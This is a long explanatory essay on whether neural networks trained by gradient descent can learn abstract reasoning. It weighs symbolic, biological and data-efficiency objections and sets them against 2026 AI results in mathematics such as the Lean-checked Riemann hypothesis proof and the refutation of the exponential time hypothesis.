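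The network's answer is consistent with the examples, which fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" as well as "copy every digit." People prefer the second rule, so they differ from the network in inductive bias. A designer can give the network this preference by connecting each output only to its own input and making all four connections share one weight. The first three digits then train the shared weight to 1, and the network copies a final 1 correctly even though no training example ended in 1.

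The example is therefore strong evidence against one kind of network, but not against gradient descent in general. Transformers also use the same weights at every position in a passage, and Skalse notes that some people think attention lets these models reason more as if they had variables. But sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a rule will extend to every unfamiliar number or word, so Marcus's question remains open for transformers.

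### Would the same arguments rule out brains?

Skalse's essay, from the time of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, lists ten reasons to doubt strong scaling, the view that larger versions of existing language models would reach general intelligence. One is that steady improvement is weak evidence by itself. A table that stored every text it was given would also get better at predicting the next word as it grew, but it would need an impossible amount of data to become intelligent. Skalse also restates the language-of-thought argument, saying that most networks are like fixed circuits, while an intelligent system needs something more like programs with variables.

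Another argument is that GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, so it may have memorised many chess positions without learning to search through possibilities. Language models also could not keep adding to their long-term knowledge after training, because learning new material tends to overwrite the old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Skalse did not consider any of these arguments a strong refutation, and the GPT-3 examples are now old.

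A commenter replied that most of the direct arguments would also show that people lack general intelligence. Brains consist of neurons, so if networks can't represent programs or a language of thought, it is unclear why brains can. People who play chess can't fold a protein from a description of the rules, and people forget things too. Skalse answered that the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent, so it could have abilities that such training does not produce.

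Brains show that networks of neurons can reason, so the commenter's reply defeats any argument that relies only on what networks are made of. It is weaker against arguments about how training changes the weights. People do extend the identity function to odd numbers, but facts about brains don't change the zero gradient in the example. Skalse's answer is fair, but it shows only that brains and trained networks might differ and gives no reason to think that gradient descent can't acquire what brains have.

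### Adding separate machinery for symbols

Marcus wants hybrid systems, in which deep learning handles much of perception and symbolic programs handle much of abstract reasoning. A symbolic program can represent a statement such as "dogs have noses" explicitly and draw conclusions from it by rule. Marcus does not claim that neurons are incapable of this, but he argues that the only network models that explained the facts about human language were those with mechanisms that correspond to operations on variables. In 2018 he guessed that some parts of any generally intelligent system would correspond to symbolic operations and others would not.

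By 2025 many language models could write and run code while solving a problem. Marcus argued that year that their success with such tools supported hybrid systems, because a code interpreter manipulates symbols. This is a reasonable point about those systems, but a test of his view then has to exclude the tools. If a network with no symbolic component learned a new rule and applied it reliably to values far outside its training data, that would be evidence against the need for separate machinery.

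Marcus could still say that the network had implemented symbols internally. That would preserve the claim that reasoning needs symbols but give up the claim that designers must add them. McCoy and colleagues reach a similar view from their own results, since their networks had no built-in symbols. They caution that the structure might depend on training data written by people, who may themselves be symbolic reasoners.

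### Starting with knowledge about the world

Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn quickly because they begin with, or acquire very early, intuitive theories of how objects move and what other people want. People use these theories to build causal models, which let them explain events and predict the effects of actions. A system that only recognises patterns may detect that two events occur together without being able to predict what would happen if someone prevented one of them.

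The built-in structure may be small. In *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Shimon Ullman proposes that infants start with "proto concepts", simple mechanisms that generate their own teaching signals. One model of infant learning starts with a detector for a particular pattern of motion that reliably indicates a hand, and uses it to learn what hands look like. The model then uses hands handling objects to learn to detect which way a person is looking, which helps it infer people's goals. The initial detector leads the learner towards the concepts of a hand and a goal, although neither is innate.

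Ullman also suggests that designers might discover such starting structures by computation instead of copying them from the brain. If so, the structures would not have to be written by hand. An earlier stage of training might supply them to a network, as evolution supplied them to infants.

This position mainly predicts how much experience a learner needs. McCoy and colleagues note that LLMs receive orders of magnitude more language than children do, so an LLM that reasons well is only weak evidence against this position. A network would be stronger evidence if it started with no special knowledge, received about as much experience as a child, and acquired the child's understanding of causes and goals. In a partial test, Lake and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera learned to match many common words to objects.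 That weakens the case for built-in knowledge in early word learning, but matching words to objects requires far less than a causal model. Lake has also worked on training ordinary networks to combine words systematically.

### Searching for programs with a network as guide

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because enough training or prior knowledge can produce that skill. He defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his view, deep networks are good at recognising and blending patterns from their training data, but solving an unfamiliar problem requires assembling a new program, or sequence of steps. To test this ability, he designed the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids.

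Program search looks for the steps directly. Given a few examples, a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one reproduces them all. Skalse notes that such systems can learn a text transformation from about five examples. The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 10 possible operations at each step, there are a million six-step programs. Chollet proposes using a trained network to predict which operations are worth trying. If it narrowed each step to the three most promising, the computer would have to check only 3⁶ = 729 programs.

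In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop announced a company, Ndea, to pursue this combination. If Chollet is right, a network that answers directly, without searching, will adapt poorly to rules unlike any in its training. A network that learned such rules from a few examples in one pass would be evidence against his view. Reasoning models are a harder case because they can try several approaches before they answer. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching for programs written in ordinary language. This is plausible. But if every chain of thought counts as program search, his view no longer conflicts with the claim that gradient descent can produce reasoning, because gradient descent would have trained both the network that proposes the steps and the search itself.

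### Keeping gradient descent and adding biases

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio take a middle position. They agree that ordinary networks lack something that deliberate reasoning needs, but they want to supply it as inductive biases in a network that gradient descent still trains end to end.

Some proponents of built-in structure take their biases from features of conscious thought. A person can hold only a few concepts in mind at once, so the network should pass information through a channel that admits only a few items. A typical statement relates only a few variables, as in "if I drop the ball, it will fall", so the network should divide its knowledge among modules that each handle a small part. When something changes, usually only a few of these relations change. If someone puts on dark glasses, everything looks different, but the laws of motion are the same. A network with suitable modules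 could adjust one of them and keep the rest, instead of relearning the whole scene.

If these biases help, a network that has them should need fewer new examples to adapt to a change like the dark glasses than an ordinary network of the same size with the same training. If ordinary transformers adapted just as quickly, the added biases would be unnecessary. DeepSeek's large gain in mathematics came from a new reward rather than a new architecture, which is some evidence that training can contribute more to reasoning than Goyal and Bengio expected. This evidence is not conclusive, because school competition problems do not measure how quickly a model adapts when the world changes.

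## The argument that brains learn in ways current training does not

Even if the brain has no ready-made symbols and learns nearly everything, it could be a poor guide to what current training can do. People learn throughout their lives and from far fewer words than an LLM. Evolution has also given them many rewards and reflexes that shape what they learn. If reasoning depends on these features, then the brain's ability to learn it is only weak evidence that LLMs can. Researchers who hold this view disagree about which features matter most, and some think the brain does use something like backpropagation.

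### A learner with a built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay revised in January 2026, he proposes that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and does nothing useful until it has learned to. It consists of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It produces innate reflexes and sends the signals that train the rest of the brain.

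Byrnes thinks genes supply the learning subsystem's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the subsystem is not a blank slate. A programmer does much the same for a network with random starting weights. In support, he cites the cortex's broad uniformity and research suggesting that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements. But he warns that studies of infants are hard to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience.

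Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, has adopted much of this account. In an essay for *Asterisk* magazine, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals. Pretraining uses one simple signal, the error in predicting the next word. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have built many different signals for different brain areas and turned them on at different ages, which together would form a curriculum.

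Genes cannot specify a signal for every concept a person will learn. Byrnes suggests that the brain contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose something small and dark scuttles towards a child, and innate circuits make the child flinch. A thought assessor learns which activity in the cortex tends to come just before a flinch. Neurons that represent spiders are good predictors, so their connections to the assessor grow stronger. Later, hearing "there's a spider on your back" can trigger the same fear, although evolution provided no response to those words.

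Songbirds offer some evidence that brains can generate training signals from learned information. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the memorised song or strays further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

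These examples concern fear, song and simple associations, and none shows that abstract reasoning needs special training signals. Innate rewards for play and exploration might lead children to experiences that teach them about causes, but this is still a conjecture. Designers could also add more training signals and train a network on them by gradient descent, so a lack of signals would not be a fault in gradient descent. Byrnes goes further and expects LLMs to fall short of general intelligence. He thinks researchers will turn to systems that learn a model of the world, use it to plan, and keep updating it.

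### Why neuroscientists doubted backpropagation

A more basic question is whether the brain uses gradients at all. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) traces the widespread doubt that it does to a 1989 article by Francis Crick. The objection is that backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same connections that carried the activity forwards, whereas a neuron normally sends signals along its output fibre in only one direction. A second set of connections could carry the errors back, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections.

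In the network with two weights, calculating the first weight's gradient of −8 required multiplying by the second weight, which was 1. If a brain instead used a separate return connection whose strength didn't match, such as −1, the result would be +8, and learning would lower the first weight when it should raise it. A computer can look up the second weight, but in the brain there is no obvious way for the strength of one connection to be read at another.

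### Learning from the change between prediction and outcome

O'Reilly argues that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, can approximate backpropagation without separate error signals. Many connected cortical areas excite each other in both directions, so a change in one area spreads to the others. In O'Reilly's theory, the error is the difference between a neuron's activity at two moments. The process takes about a fifth of a second:

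1. Activity from the senses spreads through the cortex. Many fairly weak connections from higher areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus.
2. Neurons in lower areas then fire a burst through a few very strong connections. This replaces the prediction in the pulvinar with what actually happened.
3. The pulvinar sends its new activity back to the cortex, and two-way connections spread the change through the network.
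4. Each connection grows stronger or weaker depending on how the activity at its two ends has changed.

The rule for the last step multiplies the sending neuron's activity by the receiving neuron's during the outcome, then subtracts the product of their activities during the prediction phase. Suppose an input neuron has a constant activity of 1. It excites a middle neuron to 0.5, and the middle neuron excites a prediction neuron to 0.4. The outcome then raises the prediction neuron to 0.8, and the connection back to the middle neuron raises that neuron to 0.6.

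| Connection | Outcome product | Prediction product | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle to prediction | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | +0.28 |
| Input to middle | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | +0.10 |

A learning rate would scale both changes down. The earlier connection grows stronger because the middle neuron's own activity rose, without a separate error signal reaching it. If the prediction had been correct, no activity would have changed, so the connections would have stayed the same. The rule also eases the problem of matching the strengths of forward and return connections. Swapping the sending and receiving neurons leaves the product unchanged, so both connections change by the same amount. This helps only where neurons have connections in both directions.

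To learn this way, a connection must respond to a change in activity and not just to its overall level. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), using slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They stimulated the incoming fibres for 100 milliseconds at 25 or 50 pulses a second, then for another 100 milliseconds at the same or the other rate. They drove the receiving neuron with a matching low or high current. After ten repetitions, they waited half an hour and measured the connection's strength.

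| Stimulation | Change in strength | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | +42% | 15 |
| High, then low | −27% | 10 |
| Low throughout | +12% | 15 |
| High throughout | +9% | 8 |

The researchers found no significant change in the two steady conditions. The main rival account is Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together. Simple versions predict that steady high stimulation would strengthen connections the most. They also can't explain why the same total stimulation strengthened connections in one order and weakened them in the other. That difference of 69 percentage points has a standard error of about 18, so it is unlikely due to chance. The evidence that rising stimulation works better than steady high stimulation is weaker, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of about 17.

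The experiment supports O'Reilly's rule for individual connections, but the neurons came from the hippocampus, and the researchers imposed the activity. They did not test whether a living neocortex produces predictions and outcomes at the right moments. The theory's timing has also changed, from outcomes about every 100 milliseconds in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) to a full cycle of about 200 milliseconds in the 2026 version. The proposed chemistry is also unconfirmed. It requires an enzyme that strengthens connections to respond faster than another that weakens them.

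O'Reilly claims more broadly that this is the only theory that fits both the biology and the need for a powerful learning method. One of the main reasons is that backpropagation has trained LLMs and nearly every other powerful network, while no other method has had comparable success. This is a reasonable way to choose a hypothesis about the brain, but it would again be circular to use that hypothesis as evidence that backpropagation will produce reasoning.

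### Error signals for individual neurons

Other theories propose that neurons keep error signals and ordinary activity in different places rather than at different times. Many neurons in the cortex have long branches, called apical dendrites, that reach towards the brain's surface and receive feedback from other areas, while ordinary input arrives nearer the cell body. If each neuron's apical dendrites received a different teaching signal, the neuron could use it to adjust its own connections. Chemicals such as dopamine are less precise because they carry much the same signal to large groups of neurons.

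Such signals are hard to look for because researchers rarely know which neurons should become more active for an animal to improve. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this by designing a task in which they chose the neurons that mattered. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and used their activity to control a striped pattern on a screen. The pattern turned towards a target when the first group was more active than the second, and the mouse received a reward when the pattern reached the target. The mice learned the task within a week, according to an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences news report on the version published in *Nature* in February 2026.

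The researchers compared activity in each neuron's upper dendrite with activity near its cell body. When the pattern moved towards the target, dendrites in the first group responded more strongly than the activity near the cell body would predict, and those in the second group responded less strongly. When the pattern moved away, these differences reversed. This happened in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way.

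To test whether learning depended on these signals, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. This is good evidence that the dendrites matter, but the inhibitory cells also made the neurons less active overall, which could have disrupted learning in other ways. The signals might help control behaviour in the moment without changing any connections between neurons. They also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas the signals in standard backpropagation reflect the error itself.

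These results fit several possible mechanisms. For example, *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a simulated network in which each dendrite computes an error by subtracting local inhibition from feedback. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone and two colleagues suggest that a single neuron's dendrites may compute something like a three-layer network. So brains might solve credit assignment in ways machine learning researchers have not thought of.

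The evidence considerably weakens Crick's objection, though it doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation. Marblestone's argument holds whether or not it does. He told Patel that the brain might use "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers, in which case the brain's advantage would come from what it learns to predict and when.

### A hundred million words

The clearest difference between people and LLMs is that LLMs need far more language to learn. BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly the most that a child hears by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times the child's total.

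One could reply that children also receive a huge amount of information through their eyes, ears and skin. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, objects that most of it is redundant. Someone looking at a screen receives many bits per second, but most of what they see is predictable. Estimates of the useful content of an image are often a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People who are blind or deaf receive much less sensory information, yet their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal.

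Children can also choose what to learn about, which should make their data more useful. Gwern doubts that this explains the whole gap, because children often watch the same video hundreds of times and explore new games almost at random. Even poor choices could help if they match what a child can currently learn, but neither side has measured how much this contributes.

Networks do better in narrower comparisons. Gwern mentions experiments in which LLMs learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book, and others that compared vision networks with chicks raised in virtual reality. In many such tests, networks seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. This makes it harder to explain why pretraining takes so much data. Part of the reason may be breadth, since an LLM learns far more facts than any person knows.

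### Gwern's hypothesis about large brains

Gwern proposes that brains generalize well because they are enormous and remember few details. The brain has more than 500 times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights, and it learns from much less text. Gwern suggests that the brain makes large changes as it learns, which disrupt memorized details and push it towards general rules. Without these changes, such a large network might memorize everything and generalize badly.

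The idea draws on an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on arithmetic problems until it made almost no errors on them, but it still failed nearly all the problems they had held back. After much more training, it began to solve those too. A common explanation is that a penalty on large weights gradually favours a simple general method over a memorised list of answers. On the hilly landscape of error, the network first settles in a narrow valley, where it has memorised the answers, and later reaches a wider one. Gwern thinks a high learning rate could "catapult" a very large network out of the narrow valley sooner.

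This would help explain why people forget most of their early childhood and why children's abilities often develop in spurts. Gwern suggests testing the idea by training a network with more than 10 trillion weights for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. The network should remember less than an ordinary LLM but generalize better to hard problems.

The hypothesis is highly speculative, and Gwern rates it "unlikely". Grokking in a small network can take a very long time, so it is a big assumption that a much larger network would do it quickly on varied data. If the hypothesis were true, however, it would strengthen the case for gradient descent, because brains would differ from LLMs in size, data and learning rate, all of which training could reproduce.

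### Learning that doesn't stop

An LLM can learn from its prompt, but its weights normally stay the same after training, so it doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation. People keep what they learn and build on it. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts and therefore learns the next one faster. The new concept may also improve the mathematician's understanding of earlier ones.

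Neural network researchers long thought that catastrophic forgetting was the main obstacle. According to one influential theory, the brain avoids it by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and then gradually training the cortex on them, mixed with other memories. Lampinen argues that forgetting is less of a problem in large pretrained models. In wider networks, new learning interferes less with earlier learning, partly because the gradients for different tasks overlap less. LLMs are also trained in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

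Lampinen considers cumulative learning the bigger weakness. LLMs can keep notes, look up documents, or undergo further training on what they worked out in a prompt. These methods help, but a prompt can hold only so many notes, and frequently updating the weights takes a lot of compute. Unlike an LLM, the brain has no sharp boundary between short-term and long-term learning, since its connections can change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. O'Reilly describes one fast form of learning in which activity in a neuron's dendrites leaves a trace for several seconds, so a later outcome can change the connections that were active earlier.

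Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to show why this matters. Suppose researchers removed all traces of linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further, because each concept depends on others that its weights do not contain. A person who studied the same books for months could become familiar with the ideas as their brain changed.

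Critics reply that the model could write explanations for itself and use them in later steps, much as it uses a chain of thought. Byrnes answers that the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbooks. The experiment would be a good test of this disagreement, but nobody has run it on this scale. Even if the model failed, a system that also updated its weights by gradient descent might succeed.

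### What evolution and prompts contribute

Another reply is that the data comparison ignores evolution. A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas an LLM starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining has to provide what humans get from both evolution and childhood.

Cannell's point about the size of the genome limits this reply. The human genome has about 3 billion letters that can carry two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a pretrained network in the genome, though it could have stored the learning rules, wiring plan and training signals that Byrnes and Marblestone describe. The reply explains why children need less data, but it also supports Marblestone's claim that LLMs lack something useful.

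In-context learning is a fairer comparison with how an adult learns, because adults and LLMs both start with extensive experience and can pick up a new task from a few examples. LLMs compare less favourably when the task takes months to learn or depends on concepts nobody has written about.

The most general reply is that a different method can reach the same ability. Lampinen notes that an LLM may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician but could still find something new in it. Needing more data makes training expensive, but it rules out an ability only when there isn't enough data. In mathematics and programming, a computer can generate new problems and check the answers, so a model can practise far more than any person. In an experimental science, observations may be few, slow and costly, so the brain's ability to learn from little data could matter much more.

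## The argument from results in mathematics and science

The argument from results assumes that different methods can produce the same ability, so it looks at what trained systems have done rather than at how the brain works. If a result would count as abstract or scientific reasoning from a person, it also counts from a trained network. Few people deny that proving a famous conjecture takes abstract reasoning. The dispute is over how much gradient descent contributed, because the systems with the best results also had search, proof checkers and other tools, and sometimes an expert to guide them.

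Even if results in mathematics and science show that gradient-based learning can extend to abstract reasoning, a network's resemblance to the visual cortex is still a bad argument for that conclusion.

### General methods and growing computation

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known statement of this outlook in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched deeply overtook programs designed around how strong players think. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge usually helped at first but held back progress in the long run.

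Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning. His lesson therefore does not single out gradient descent, and a system that searches through possible proofs fits it as well as a network that writes a proof directly. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he questioned whether LLMs are a good example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text.

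Scaling laws made part of the idea measurable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next word or word fragment. When compute was divided well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to the compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

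Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In this example, perplexity falls from 20 to 14.5 and then to 10.8. The law forecasts how well a model will predict text, but not which problems it will be able to solve.

### Faster progress in 2026

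In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on company code that the models had not been trained on. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

Under a power law, progress should slow as compute grows steadily. In the example above, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.33 and the next by only 0.29. To avoid this slowdown, either compute must have grown much faster than before, or something else must have improved, such as the training methods or the data.

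Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so these models used at most a few hundred times as much compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, training a model of the same capability would take one thirty-sixth as much compute after two years.

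Kaplan credits researchers' ideas more than larger computers, which complicates the bitter lesson. But a better way to train any network is still a general method in Sutton's sense. Kaplan's totals do not show whether some of the improvements resemble the inductive biases that Goyal and Bengio wanted to add for reasoning. Kaplan also argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, so even a dramatic fall in loss is only indirect evidence, and solved problems are more direct.

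### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, it states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If they do, the count of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value. For example, a standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, and the hypothesis implies that this is within about 550 of the true number, which is 78,498.

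In August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. But the attempt built on earlier human work to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, which controls how the primes divide among groups such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

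The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier version of the problem. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 10 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

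In a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude got round this. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right place to try it. Claude then outpaced him. The proof imitates repeated zeros by applying an operation called a theta lift many times, and Claude came up with the number of repetitions, which is the square root of the number of terms in a certain sum. A sum with a million terms therefore needs a thousand repetitions. By his own account, Alpöge has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, so Claude must have supplied much more than routine detail.

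Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge released only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after confirming four things:

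1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted it.

Independent checkers matter because Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found many bugs in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. He had just written a checker that comes with a formal proof of its reliability, and the community ran it on Alpöge's code.

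Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second kernel also accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas behind the main theorems. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. People still have trouble following the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, a working draft written with help from AI models, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

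### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis needed much less human guidance. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. The formula is a string of clauses with three variables each, as in "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, states the hypothesis exactly in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. If c were 0.1, going from 100 variables to 1,000 would raise the time from about a thousand steps to about 10³⁰. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

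In October 2026, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that eventually beats every such bound. In OpenAI's version, the exponent is roughly n multiplied by log log n / √(log n) instead of by c. This fraction approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant. The table, which uses base-2 logarithms and ignores a constant factor, shows that it shrinks extremely slowly.

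| Number of variables | Fraction that multiplies n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 4/4 = 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) | 10/32 = 0.31 |

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms just tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. The discovery is therefore purely theoretical, and it required an idea about the limits of computation.

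*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of who did what. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had posed the problem in 1999, and the paper draws on a large human literature, with 92 references. The paper does not specify whether the 14 million tokens came from one long attempt or many, or which tools the model could use.

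Both companies produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but Szeider confirmed that the formal statement still expresses the intended result. Experts could follow this argument much sooner than they could the Riemann proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and Cook reported another by late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

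### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's result of 2 December 2026 concerns the class group, which measures how far a number system departs from unique factorisation. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails if numbers of the form a + b√−5 are also allowed, because 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each class group should appear as more and more number systems are examined. In the simplest setting, a group's frequency should be inversely proportional to its number of symmetries. Of the two possible groups with nine elements, one has 6 symmetries and the other has 48, so the first should appear eight times as often.

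Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of DeepMind's Gemini 4 model proved one case of the conjecture. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems. Because a specialist was involved, this result is weaker evidence than the 3-SAT algorithm of what a model can do alone.

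### How many problems the systems failed to solve

Famous successes could mislead if companies try many problems and announce only the ones that happen to suit AI. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. That is an extraordinary number of solutions, but Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so it must have received more than 3,700.

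The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Riemann hypothesis answers the worry about selection. He says people had for decades named it as the result that would signal very capable AI, so a company could not have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year.

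Yudkowsky's point is a good one, though other problems that people named in advance are still open. The best known is P versus NP, which asks in effect whether a fast algorithm exists for 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far too slow to settle it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, because he believes it requires new techniques that AI will not find on its own. But he also admits that he did not foresee AI finding proofs at all, so his prediction is weak evidence that the method has reached a limit.

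### What search and checking can add

A proof checker lets a system make many attempts and keep one that works. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct proof of some theorem. With 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the checker can identify a correct proof. If the chance per attempt were one in a trillion, the chance of any success in 3,000 attempts would be only about 3 in a billion. Search can therefore make success reliable, but only if the model's chance on each attempt is not too small.

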